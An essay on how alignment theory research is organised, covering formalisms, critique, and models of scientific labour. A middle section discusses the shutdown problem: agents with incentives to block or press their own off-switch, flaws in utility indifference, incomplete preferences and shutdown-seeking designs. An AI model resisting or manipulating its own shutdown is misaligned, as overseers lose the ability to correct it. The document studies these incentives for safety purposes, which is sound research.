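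Critics don't say what the minimum is, but a simple calculation suggests how program size might matter. Suppose each informed reader has a 40% chance of spotting a given mistake, independently of the others. Then one reader catches it 40% of the time, two 64%, four 87% and eight 98%. If two people write each paper, a program of three has one other member to read it, and a program of six has four. So thirty theorists would catch 40% of mistakes in ten groups of three and 87% in five groups of six, but merging into a single group would add only another 13 points or so. On these assumptions the argument favours fewer, larger programs, but most of the benefit comes from going from ten groups to five.

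Some evidence suggests that small programs go unchecked. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* found no published critique of work on formalising structure and agency, on the boundary between agents and their environment, on what optimisation is, or on using formal models to predict the properties of powerful agents. It estimated that each of these four agendas occupied between half a person and ten people. But its compilers spent only about an hour on each entry. It also listed four separate critics of natural abstractions, which it put at one to ten people, so some small programs do get criticised. A year later Arb Research reported that technical critiques were "somewhat rare" across the field, and admitted that its own coverage of them was probably poor.

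By contrast, a forum commenter complained that there is too much criticism. Writing about research in the style of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the commenter distinguished two kinds of preparadigmatic work: finding what is wrong with somebody else's paradigm, and finding a useful new one. The commenter thought nearly everything published on the forum was the first kind because forum discussion rewards it, whereas people in science and engineering try hard to build on the work of others.

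Both observations could be right. Checking a particular lemma requires knowing the formalism, while someone can argue in an afternoon that a whole approach is misguided. If a careful disagreement takes 100 hours, as estimated, that would explain why there is plenty of broad criticism and little detailed criticism. The commenter saw much less of the problem in academic-style papers about alignment, which suggests that some of it comes from the forum and would remain there even if everyone used the same mathematics.

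Whether small programs need to grow depends partly on who else can check their work. A program with three members may still use mathematics that many people know. Influence diagrams extend Pearl's causal graphs, and Watanabe, a statistician, developed singular learning theory without alignment researchers. An outside mathematician can find an error in a proof without caring about alignment, but is less likely to notice that the definitions don't capture the alignment problem. To catch that, the program needs people who know both the mathematics and the problem.

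Merging programs would not simply combine their members' strengths. *Research Reflections* describes a decade in which research partnerships began with a common project and slowly drifted apart. It attributes this to the lack of a paradigm, which leaves people to follow their own sense of progress until they disagree so deeply about what is promising that they part ways. If small groups formed this way, a theorist who moves to a program she thinks misguided will referee its work poorly and teach it even less well. She might also stop doing the work she was good at. A commenter who had watched progress in theoretical neuroscience recalled that full, open-minded conversations between experts with different viewpoints were rare and often critical.

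One researcher had been giving roughly the same talk for a year when, at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University in spring 2025, a discussion of it with Scott Garrabrant felt concrete and usable. Over the following weeks, the researcher's usual colleagues seemed to have ended up in the same place after exploring separately. This is one person's impression, others may not share it, and the people involved already knew one another well. But if they did come back together, it seems to have been because they talked, not because they had agreed on a standard beforehand.

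### The same work under different names

Different vocabulary may also hide repeated work. If some programs are working on the same problem in different words, and researchers find earlier work mainly by searching for words or knowing the right people, a theorist can spend a year proving a result that already exists. One commenter, discussing how to connect people in preparadigmatic fields, said that any independent researcher is very likely to have some private terminology. Another said that ordinary searches usually fail to turn up similar ideas because the terms differ completely, even where the ideas are essentially the same.

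In principle, incompatible formalisms can do more damage than wasting a year of someone's work, because they can hide negative results. A proof that something cannot work is valuable because other people can then stop trying. If another group were studying, under another name, one of the problems that Kosoy and Pathak proved NP-hard, it could go on looking for a fast algorithm without finding any warning in its own literature. Finding out how often this has happened in alignment theory would require checking particular theorems.

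Two groups that reach the same conclusion by different routes, without having read each other, give more reason to believe it than one group would. But until somebody notices that the conclusions are the same, the field has done the work twice and is no more confident than if it had done it once.

A common formalism is one way to make sure people notice when their results are related, and a good index might be another. One commenter proposed a site where users and software link posts with labels such as "same as", "contradicts", "supports" and "part of", and other users confirm each link before the site shows it as solid. Someone replied that most of this would have to be automatic, because people with deep knowledge have little time to read other people's ideas, let alone file them. That is a real obstacle, since confirming that two theorems in different formalisms are the same requires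 someone who understands both. But the index would let the field limit that work to pairs that look alike.

Even researchers who use the same words may mean different things by them. According to the 2024 review, Grietzer and Jha would like to retire the word "alignment" because it covers six different problems, including preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI reasoning intelligible, getting systems to solve the problem a user specified, and having them learn a human utility function. If theorists agreed on one vocabulary, they could still misunderstand each other, and might take longer to notice because their terms would match.

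### Unification as a virtue

Critics of variety can also argue more generally that unification is a virtue in any science. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) sets out this idea to ask whether it applies to machine learning, where the transformer architecture has spread from translation to vision, speech and protein structure. The search for unity has driven much of the work in physics, and the Standard Model of particles is the leading example. Biologists welcomed Darwinism, and later the Modern Synthesis, partly because each gave a single account of very diverse facts.

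One reason to value unifying accounts is that the facts they cover may have a common basis. Scientists unify in this sense when they redescribe apparently independent phenomena as results of the same few entities and processes. All matter consists of the same elementary particles under four forces, so we can reasonably expect to learn something by redescribing a phenomenon in those terms.

That expectation is reasonable only where there is a common basis. Fishman and Hancox-Li tested whether artificial neural networks share one with the brain, which would justify hoping that a single architecture will lead to human-like intelligence. They used six minimum requirements for a biologically inspired network that a researcher had listed in 1998. The networks of that time met two, and today's are hardly closer to meeting the rest. Developers train them by sending a global error signal back through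 the network because this is much more efficient, although brains appear to learn from local information. They conclude that people adopted these designs because they worked, and that their success in many domains does not yet show that they have the same basis as a mind.

Even if the arguments above fail, a shared formalism could have the more modest benefit of making papers easier to read. Researchers in computer vision now feel they can easily read papers about language, which used to require training in computational linguistics, because both fields use the same architecture. Critics of pluralism want the same ease for alignment theory, and a common notation might be enough to provide it.

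Physicists prize unification that reduces the number of independent assumptions a theory needs. The theories of concepts and decisions would be unified in this sense if someone showed that any agent able to decide well under certain conditions must use concepts that satisfy mediation and redundancy. One set of assumptions would then explain what now takes two, and the field would have learned something about agents. Rewriting both theories in a common notation would not by itself reduce the number of independent assumptions.

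Healthy sciences probably don't always move towards unity, either. Philosophers dispute how unified even physics is. Gautheron and Omodei's study of supersymmetry, *How research programs come apart*, discusses Peter Galison's view that subcultures within a field coordinate through local exchanges in "trading zones". On his account, these exchanges can fail, and science does not necessarily become more integrated. A theorem linking two programs, or a conference where their members meet, would be a trading zone.

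Unifying early also carries risks. Fishman and Hancox-Li name path dependency and a loss of methodological diversity, and they think that many of their worries apply to any methodological field. In alignment theory, the worry is that a standard formalism may settle a question before anyone has thought to ask it. If theorists had agreed in 2018 to state everything in causal graphs, each would have started by choosing the variables, and Garrabrant's question of where the variables come from would have been hard to state. A standard with one probability distribution per agent would likewise have excluded the infra-Bayesian response to Alice and Bob.

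Critics can answer that a field can change its standard. Doing so takes few new translations. If theorists have linked eight formalisms to one hub and then decide that another of the eight would be better, they need six new translations. That brings the total to 13, less than half of the 28 needed to link every pair directly. Finding out that the hub was a mistake is harder, because the people best placed to notice are those working outside it, and under a common standard there would be few of them.

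## The view that shared problems matter more than a shared formalism

Some researchers think the field should agree on its problems rather than on a formalism. People using different mathematics could then compare their results even if they couldn't use one another's proofs.

### Solving other people's problems

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, draws this view from Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms gain their status by being "more successful than their competitors in solving a few problems" that practitioners already regard as acute. Kwa infers that a paradigm forms when one approach produces work that even its rivals find impressive, not when researchers exchange ideas until they settle on an average of their views. He therefore advises researchers to talk to people in other camps mainly to learn which problems they care about, and then to work on those problems with their own tools. These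 camps include experimenters as well as theorists, so a successful approach would have to impress both.

Kwa was disagreeing with John Wentworth's advice to newcomers in *How to get into independent research on alignment agency*. Wentworth says a researcher must spend a lot of effort explaining her frames, tools and strategy because the field has no shared frames. He considers this a necessary step towards a paradigm. She also needs to do it to get paid, since funders and colleagues can't engage with work whose point they don't see. He advises her to read other people's explanations too, including vague ones, so that she can put her ideas in terms they will understand.

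Wentworth and Kwa partly agree. Wentworth wants newcomers to start by asking what the field's most important problems are and how they will solve them, and Kwa grants that people need to develop their frames before they can solve anything. They disagree about who should choose the problems. Wentworth wants newcomers to draw up their own list and defend it to others, while Kwa wants them to get the list from others.

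Explaining a frame works only if people read the explanation, and Wentworth says that many experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because arguing takes so much work. A solution to a problem they already care about would be more likely to get their attention. But Kwa's advice assumes that people care about the right problems. In *The plan*, Wentworth says that people thinking about agency or alignment don't know which questions are most important. If he is right, a researcher could solve a problem that others care about, only for it to turn out not to matter.

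A participant in the discussion *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature* defines a paradigm as a single solution to problems that people thought were separate. Newton's physics explained both a falling apple and the moon's orbit. On this definition, nobody could have listed the unified problem beforehand, which is a reason to let researchers follow their own frames. But people already wanted to predict the moon's motion, so Newton's success also fits Kwa's account.

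### Agreeing on what success would achieve

In 2022 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed that researchers try to agree on whether each agenda, if it succeeded, would contribute meaningfully to aligning an AI as capable as humans. They could still disagree about which agenda was best and how likely each was to succeed.

The writer thought this would take deliberate effort. Researchers can't yet test their methods on the systems that matter, so someone has to examine the assumptions behind those methods directly. The writer called this "steering" and called work within an agenda "rowing". Steering includes stating assumptions clearly, attacking them with technical arguments, and inventing new agendas, as Refine tried to do. One example to follow was Stuart Armstrong's work suggesting that anyone hoping to have an AI learn human values had relied on a false assumption about what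 it could infer.

Wentworth offers a little evidence that this kind of agreement is easier to reach than agreement on a ranking. He and Evan Hubinger, who evaluates grant applications, once discussed how they would judge the same applications. They expected to rank them very differently but mostly agree on which deserved funding, because each would support a project that made sense on a view he considered plausible but probably wrong. They were only guessing, though, and the bar for funding was low because money was abundant at the time.

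The proposal would be hardest to apply to the disagreement its author thought was the biggest barrier, which is how much experiments on weaker systems reveal about stronger ones. If an agenda aims to align today's models, a researcher who expects the result to carry over to stronger systems will say that success would help a great deal, while one who expects nothing to carry over will say it would barely help. Asking them to agree on how much success would help would only show where they disagree.

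### Room for several paradigms

Adam Shimi suggested a structure for the field that could include several paradigms. He reduced alignment to "make AIs well-behaved" without defining "AIs" or "well-behaved". Some researchers would define these terms, others would explore what the definitions imply, and others would solve the problem under a given pair of definitions. Groups could use different definitions as long as they said which ones they were using. Shimi thought a paradigm built around one abstraction, such as agency, might take decades to produce a solution, and that it was too early to settle the definitions.

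Someone objected that Shimi's structure was itself an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic, since it described how people's research fitted together. Shimi agreed, and said he had rewritten his proposal to hint that it was the right way to make the field paradigmatic. This doesn't commit anyone to a formalism, but it means that his pluralism depends on a common description of the field. Shimi also admitted that Wentworth's research on abstraction, which he called a more fundamental building block, fitted none of his categories. Other work on the foundations of concepts may be just as hard to place.

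In another discussion, one participant argued that the field should aim to be good at making paradigms, noticing when they fail and replacing them. On this view, getting a paradigm right is at least as much of the work as using it, and both require a community that can agree on what counts as progress. They wanted longer reviews, a journal and better summaries of arguments. The other participant doubted that anyone could steer the process, since a new paradigm usually arises when the old one meets cases it can't handle, and warned that formal rankings would encourage people to chase them. The first participant conceded that when experiments don't constrain research enough, popularity distorts how people judge it.

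All these positions require researchers in different camps to recognise the same problem and judge progress on it. The shutdown problem is a good test of whether they can, because people have worked on it for more than a decade using several kinds of mathematics.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They considered this so important that failing to achieve it seemed to them sufficient reason to abandon an approach. As a small model of the question, they imagined an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. They required that U should:

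- give the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button;
- give it no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button;
- give it no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it;
- give it a reason to build new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise lead it to maximise U_N, its makers' first attempt at describing what they want.

The second and third requirements are hard to satisfy together. If the agent expects 10 from continuing and gets 2 for shutting down, it will try to keep people away from the button. If it gets 15 for shutting down, it will try to have the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the two values equal would not reliably solve the problem, because the value of continuing changes as the agent learns more.

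Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, the agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it gets U_S, a utility function that rewards shutting down, plus a correction

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a],

where a is the action it took before the press and E is the expected value. The correction cancels the expected value of U_S and replaces it with what the agent would have expected had nobody pressed the button. So the agent expects the same amount either way and won't pay anything to change the chance of a press. After a press, the correction is fixed, so the agent can gain only by maximising U_S, and it shuts down.

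But before the switch is pressed, the agent behaves as if it never will be. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the machinery stops on command. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists making the agent want to preserve the switch as one of the technique's aims, and this version doesn't achieve it.

The agent may also press its own button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

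A later proposal borrowed a fix from causal models. It replaced the expected value given that nobody pressed the button with the expected value if someone outside the situation set the button to unpressed. Setting the button tells the agent nothing about the coin, so the compensation for a press falls from 10 to 5. But an agent with the arm still gets 10 on heads and 5 on tails, which averages 7.5, ignoring a constant that both options share. It expects only 5 from just watching, so it still has a reason to build the arm. The proposers thought their method met every requirement but were not very confident. Everitt and his collaborators used influence diagrams to show that indifference methods remove the incentive to control the shutdown instruction. Everitt and a co-author later pointed out that an indifferent agent still need not make sure it receives the correct instruction.

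### Incomplete preferences

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents with incomplete preferences. A maximiser of expected utility has complete preferences, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent between A and B, it will prefer B as soon as A gets slightly worse. An agent with incomplete preferences can prefer A to a slightly worse version of A and still have no preference between B and either of them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they have no preference for a longer life over a shorter one.

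In a discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, a post by Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley added a principle called Timestep Dominance. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one option to another if the first is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. In his example, an agent that leaves the button alone gets 1 at the first step and has a 10% chance of reaching a second step worth 2. An agent that blocks the button gets 0 at the first step and has a 90% chance of reaching the second. An ordinary maximiser blocks the button, because the expected total is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for blocking it and 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 for leaving it alone. An agent that follows Timestep Dominance leaves the button alone, because that yields 1 rather than 0 if shutdown comes after the first step, and 3 rather than 2 if it comes after the second.

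Wentworth and Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences follow strategies that are worse than others available to them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written during a research program in 2023, offers theorems to refute this. Another worry was that avoiding bad strategies would lead such an agent to act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley conceded that this could happen but argued that it would only fill gaps in the agent's preferences, not reverse existing ones, such as its preference against paying to block the button. His argument assumes that the agent never gives a history zero probability and later treats it as possible. He described the argument as new thinking and was not yet confident in it.

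This exchange supports Kwa's view. Wentworth works mainly on concepts and Thornley works on decision theory, but each could follow the other's argument and say where he thought it failed. Other researchers have brought more tools to the shutdown problem. *ShutdownMod* (2026) lists off-switch games, time-bounded objectives and Thornley's same-length preferences among the proposed ways to remove or counteract an agent's reasons to avoid shutdown.

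### Whether it is the same problem

Critics of the shared-problems view can reply that different formalisms often define the problem differently. Soares and colleagues stated their requirements as conditions on a utility function, but no single utility function represents an agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley therefore had to state the problem in terms of behaviour. His agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to cause or prevent the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. These requirements can apply to agents in either formalism, so people could still share the problem despite the difference in mathematics. But Thornley's list omits the earlier requirement about other agents that the agent builds.

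Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, reject outright the requirement that the agent not seek shutdown, and propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might do harm to make people press the button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that they can overcome this danger. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale cannot represent an absolute ban on ignoring a shutdown command, since a large enough reward could outweigh any finite penalty. They would give the command absolute priority over every other goal. This problem is stricter than Thornley's and needs different mathematics.

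The formalisms also treat the button press differently. Utility indifference treats it as an event whose probability the agent might change. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the human's decision to switch the agent off is evidence about what the human wants. An agent that is trying to serve the human but is unsure how therefore has a reason to accept shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that this assumes the agent is already trying to optimise the human's utility, which is a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues had made a related objection. If the makers tell an uncertain agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and it starts drugging them, it may be unsure which drug works best, but it will still resist being turned off, because its uncertainty does not extend to the mistake in its instructions.

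*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) doubts that theorists have shown the problem to be hard in the cases that matter most, where an AI would cause an existential catastrophe unless it is shut down. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem about agents manipulating their buttons applies to agents that nobody has asked to stop. A request could change an agent's beliefs about the danger of continuing, and an agent that cared about human preferences might want to honour it. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. Thorstad also removes the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage its own shutdown.

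This dispute affects how people judge solutions. Thorstad discusses experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button can delay shutdown. They rewarded the agents for choosing at random between shorter and longer games. They also scored each agent on the share of coins it collected out of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The agents did nearly as well as possible on both measures. Thorstad objects that the coin score doesn't count the coins an agent loses by not extending the game. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that always extends the game collects 100, while one that picks each length half the time averages 50.5. Both get a perfect coin score, and Thorstad notes that the shortfall can grow without limit.

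Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley intends the agent not to give anything up to live longer. Thorstad thinks the lost coins mean that the agent doesn't pursue its goals competently, so even perfect results on the existing measures would not persuade him that the problem is solved. Thornley and Thorstad can understand each other's mathematics, but they would have to agree on whether the lost coins count against the agent before either could persuade the other in the way Kwa describes.

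## What models of divided scientific labour show

Arguments about how many formalisms a field should have are partly about what happens when researchers spread out across approaches or concentrate on a few. No one can run the same field twice to compare, but since 1990 philosophers of science have studied the question with small mathematical models of research communities. In these models, they can move researchers between approaches or cut the links between researchers, and count how often the community reaches the right answer.

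### Two methods and twenty researchers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a day in 1787 that begins with the evidence favouring the phlogiston theory by 51 to 49. At noon, an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If all chemists follow the evidence, all of them believe in phlogiston before noon and none do soon afterwards. Each chemist is rational, but Kitcher calls the community badly run because, with the evidence so evenly balanced, it should have people working on both theories.

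To find out how a community should divide, he turned to a simpler case, in which researchers choose between two methods for discovering the structure of a molecule. The chance that a method succeeds is zero when nobody uses it, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling that represents the method's intrinsic prospects. One curve with this shape is

chance of success = p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where n is the number of workers, p is the ceiling, and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. With k = 0.2, the first worker brings the method 18% of the way to its ceiling, and each later one closes 18% of the remaining gap. With k = 0.02, each closes only 2%. Kitcher also assumed that at most one method can succeed, so that the community's chance is the sum of the two. He says that this only simplifies the algebra.

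Suppose twenty researchers choose between method A, with a ceiling of 0.6, and method B, with a ceiling of 0.3, and that k is 0.2 for both. If everyone uses A, the chance of success is 0.6(1 − e^(−4)) = 0.589, which is almost the ceiling. The twentieth researcher adds only 0.002 to A and would add 0.054 as the first person on B. It pays to keep moving people until another move gains nothing. For N researchers, Kitcher's formula puts that point at

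n = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k

people on A, which is 11.7 here. With 12 on A and 8 on B, the chance of success is 0.546 + 0.239 = 0.785.

If k is 0.02, the twentieth researcher adds 0.008 to A and would add only 0.006 to B. The formula assigns 27 people to A, more than the twenty available, so nobody should leave A. Putting everyone on A gives 0.198, while the 12 to 8 split gives 0.172. B is half as promising as A in both cases, but the best allocation changes because the benefit of extra workers shrinks much faster in one case than in the other. With these ceilings and twenty people, putting everyone on A is best when k is below about 0.035.

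Two people could therefore agree about the prospects of every program in alignment theory and still disagree about how to spread theorists among them, because they assume different values of k. Nobody has measured k, and the field's history is ambiguous. A few people spent six years getting infra-Bayesianism to a fast learner, which could mean that a few people are enough for such a program, or that more would have got there much sooner.

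Kitcher also considered a method that makes little progress until it has a critical mass of people. Its chance of success is p(3x² − 2x³), where p is the highest chance it can reach and x is the number of workers divided by the number needed to reach p. Suppose each program needs six people to reach a maximum chance of 5%, and at most one program can succeed. If thirty theorists work in fifteen pairs, the chance that some program succeeds is 19%. It is 25% with ten groups of three, 28% with six groups of five, 25% with five groups of six, and 5% if all thirty join one program. On these assumptions, critics are right that pairs are too small, but merging everyone would be much worse. The figures also assume that there are enough different, equally promising ideas for every group, which becomes less plausible as the number of groups grows.

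### Prizes and standards

No one assigns scientists to methods as these calculations suppose. Kitcher asked whether scientists might divide well anyway, and found that selfish motives can help. Suppose each of the twenty researchers wants to win a prize for solving the problem, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning. With k = 0.2 and everyone on A, each has a 0.589/20 = 2.9% chance of the prize. The first to switch to B would have a 5.4% chance, so researchers switch until there are 15 on A and 5 on B. The community then has a 0.76 chance of success, which is close to the best possible 0.785 and far better than the 0.589 it would have if everyone chose A because it is the better method.

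This fails when methods need a critical mass. Suppose either method needs eight people to reach its maximum chance of success. Twenty researchers could staff both fully and have a 90% chance of success. But if all twenty start on A, each has a 3% chance of the prize, and one who moved to B alone would have 1.3%. Two who moved together would have 2.3% each, so only a group of three or more would gain by moving. Kitcher therefore saw some use in laboratory heads who can take their staff with them when they change direction. Founding a new formalism alone carries a similar risk, and someone who can fund or recruit two colleagues at the start has much better odds.

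Models in which competition for a prize divides scientists among methods assume that the prize is the same whichever method wins it. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argue that this holds only where scientists share a standard, meaning basic agreement on the goals of the work and acceptable ways of reaching them. A standard determines which problems matter, what counts as solving one and how large the reward is. In a field with several standards, a scientist who moves to a less crowded one may get a smaller prize, because fewer people care about the problem she solves. They compare this to competition between video formats, where each format becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

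In one model, 1,000 scientists repeatedly choose among five clusters, each with its own standard. Each scientist joins the cluster with the highest score, which is her own preference for it, a number between 0 and 1, plus c times its share of past work. The constant c represents how much she gains from sharing a standard with others. Suppose a theorist's preference is 0.9 for a small cluster that has produced 10% of the field's work and 0.5 for a large one that has produced 50%. If c is 0.5, she scores them 0.95 and 0.75 and stays in the small cluster. If c is 1.5, the scores are 1.05 and 1.25, and she moves to the large one.

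When c is zero, the clusters stay about equal in size. When c is 1 or more, everyone ends up permanently in one cluster, and nobody can predict which one because it depends on small differences at the start. When c is between 0 and 1, and De Langhe and Greiff let scientists retire and be replaced, one cluster gains a large following, loses it, and is replaced by another. With c at 1, it took 66 rounds on average for everyone to join one cluster, but at least 390 if scientists grew more attached to whatever they had worked on.

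No cluster in this model is better than another, yet people can still converge because working alongside others is useful. So if alignment theorists all adopted one formalism, that alone would be weak evidence that it was the right one. Likewise, many small programs may survive only because theorists gain little from working alongside others or are strongly attached to their own ideas, so their survival doesn't show that theorists find each of them promising.

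De Langhe and Greiff mention that the model could include "gateways", through which scientists in one cluster benefit from work in another. They did not simulate gateways, but a translation theorem would be one. Suppose the theorist above can use the other program's results at half their value. With c at 1.5, the small program now scores 0.9 + 1.5(0.1 + 0.25) = 1.43 and the large one 0.5 + 1.5(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.33, so she stays. Translation therefore reduces the pressure to join the largest program, so people who value variety have as much reason to want it as people who want results to accumulate.

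### When colleagues' results mislead

Researchers in Kitcher's model know each method's prospects from the start, but in other models they have to learn them as they go, and their mistakes can spread. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. They already know how often the old treatment works, so using it again teaches them nothing. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks is more likely to be better, so only the last two try the new one.

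Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The four researchers share their results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Even the most optimistic researcher's confidence that the new treatment is better falls from 0.66 to 0.46, so no one uses it again, and without further trials the mistake is never corrected. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her confidence would have fallen to about 0.56 and she would have tried the treatment again.

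Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a 1998 model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each researcher starts with a random belief about the new treatment. In each round, she uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, then revises her belief based on her own results and those of the people she is linked to. The rounds continue until everyone has given up on the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better. Zollman ran the simulation 10,000 times for each setting and compared three networks. In a ring, each person sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring with one member linked to everybody, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results.

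In simulations at every group size tested, people connected in a ring settled on the better treatment most often, and people in a complete network, where everyone sees everyone else's results, did so least often. Among all possible networks of three to six people, those with fewer links were again more reliable. In a ring, only a few people see a run of bad luck, and the others go on testing the new treatment. In a highly connected network, about four times as many people change their minds after a disappointing round. But good results also spread more slowly in a ring, and the complete network reached the right answer in much less time. Sometimes a small gain in reliability came with a long delay.

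Taken literally, this suggests that alignment theorists might do better if those in different programs read less of one another's work. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests how far the result depends on its settings and finds that it holds only when the problem is hard to learn about. Suppose the old treatment works half the time and each researcher treats 1,000 patients a round. If the new treatment works 50.1% of the time, nearly half of all rounds will make it look worse than the old one. In this setting, going from full sharing to a ring raises the chance that ten researchers find the better treatment from 0.89 to 0.97. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, fewer than one round in a thousand will be misleading, so there are almost no misleading results for a sparse network to keep from spreading.

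A real community usually can't tell which of these situations it is in, so Rosenstock and colleagues think it would be bad advice to reduce communication. They have more confidence in the more general finding that communities do better when a variety of approaches lasts long enough for the better option to become clear, because it appears in many different models. Zollman called this transient diversity in a 2010 paper that opens with the slow acceptance of the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* page quotes his warning that variety should not last "so long as to hinder the convergence to one action".

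Zollman found that a scientific community can preserve a variety of approaches by limiting what its members learn from one another, or by giving them extreme initial beliefs that take more evidence to change. Either can help, but combining them preserves the variety for too long and leaves the community worse off than using just one. Alignment theory may already combine them, if researchers rarely read other programs' work closely and the programs' founders are firmly convinced of their own approaches. If so, the field would probably benefit from more exchange between programs or less conviction.

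A third way is to reduce the pressure to conform. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) adds this pressure to Zollman's model by giving researchers a bonus for each neighbour they agree with in action and a penalty for each one they differ from. Suppose a researcher expects a success rate of 0.50 from the old treatment and 0.55 from the new one, and all five of her neighbours use the old one. If the bonus and penalty are each 0.01 per neighbour, the old treatment scores 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 and the new one 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. She therefore uses the old treatment, even though she thinks the new one works better, and produces no evidence about the new one. Conformity generally made the simulated communities less accurate, and sometimes split them into groups that never agreed.

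Funders can act on this without stopping anyone from sharing results. If a grant supports a minority approach for several years, its holder can read her critics and keep working. The advantage over Zollman's two methods is that she doesn't have to be poorly informed or stubborn. But the funder has to decide which minority approaches deserve the money, and the models provide no method for choosing them.

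Sharing also helps in the model from Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018), *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, where researchers exchange arguments instead of testing treatments. A theory is a tree of hypotheses, and each hypothesis takes 30 simulated days to examine fully. As a researcher works, she may discover objections from a rival theory and look for replies within her own. She rates a theory by how many of its hypotheses have an answer to every objection found so far, and switches if a rival does much better. Researchers share everything within their group and pass on recent findings outside it with a fixed probability. Reading takes time away from research.

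Borg and colleagues ran each setting of their model 100 times with 10 to 100 researchers. They counted a run as a success if no theory ended up with more researchers than the best one. More communication helped, or at least did no harm. Groups whose members all supported the same theory and shared nothing with other groups did worst on both success and speed. Mixed groups that didn't communicate with each other were much more successful. When researchers kept quiet about objections to their own theory but shared other findings, they also did worse in like-minded groups than in mixed ones.

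This is closer to alignment theory than medical trials are, since theorists judge one another's work largely by whether it survives objections. Alignment theory's programs also resemble the like-minded groups, so the lack of detailed technical criticism between them is a reason to worry. But reading takes a simulated researcher only about a day. If it really takes closer to the 100 hours estimated earlier for a careful disagreement, constant sharing would leave little time for research.

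The models therefore give no general answer to how much researchers should communicate. Zollman (2025) surveys the subject and concludes that there is "not a simple relationship between network structure and belief". Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, simulated scientists who search in different ways and found that this variety helped only when the problems were difficult enough. Alignment is presumably difficult enough, but its difficulty also makes the hard-to-learn setting, where Zollman's effect does appear, the more relevant one.

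### Copying what looks successful

In Zollman's model, the results are noisy but unbiased, so a researcher who collects enough of them will learn the truth. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) studied what happens when researchers can't properly measure how good their theories are. They simulated communities of 20 to 200 scientists exploring an artificial world with three to eight variables. The world is mostly noise, with some regions where the variables follow a pattern. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network fitted to the data she collects. From time to time, scientists copy parts of one another's networks.

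A scientist can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data already collected, but Louis and Dubova used simulations, so they could also check theories against the simulated world. They ran 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings, including how strongly scientists preferred to copy whatever looked most successful. The simulated scientists overrated their theories however they learned from one another, and also when they worked alone. The gap between apparent and actual quality grew with the number of variables (rank correlation 0.82).

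On average, a stronger preference for successful-looking theories went with slightly higher apparent quality (a correlation of 0.17) and very slightly lower actual quality (−0.05). The effects were larger at the extremes, where the preference improved the worst quarter of theories (0.36) and damaged the best quarter (−0.57). With a strong preference rather than none, the median error fell from 168 to 114 in the worst quarter and rose from 68 to 88 in the best. Copying helped scientists in the model abandon bad theories, but it made them so alike that they stopped finding better ones. When Louis and Dubova used an optimiser to find the settings that made theories look best, the result ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success.

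Whether this matters for alignment theory depends on which are more important, its best theories or its worst. If one sound theory would be enough, the field should care about its best work, and copying whatever looks promising is a bad strategy. If the greater danger is that a developer relies on a bad theory, removing the worst ones has some value. The two aims are partly compatible, because researchers could expose bad theories through criticism without all adopting the same promising one.

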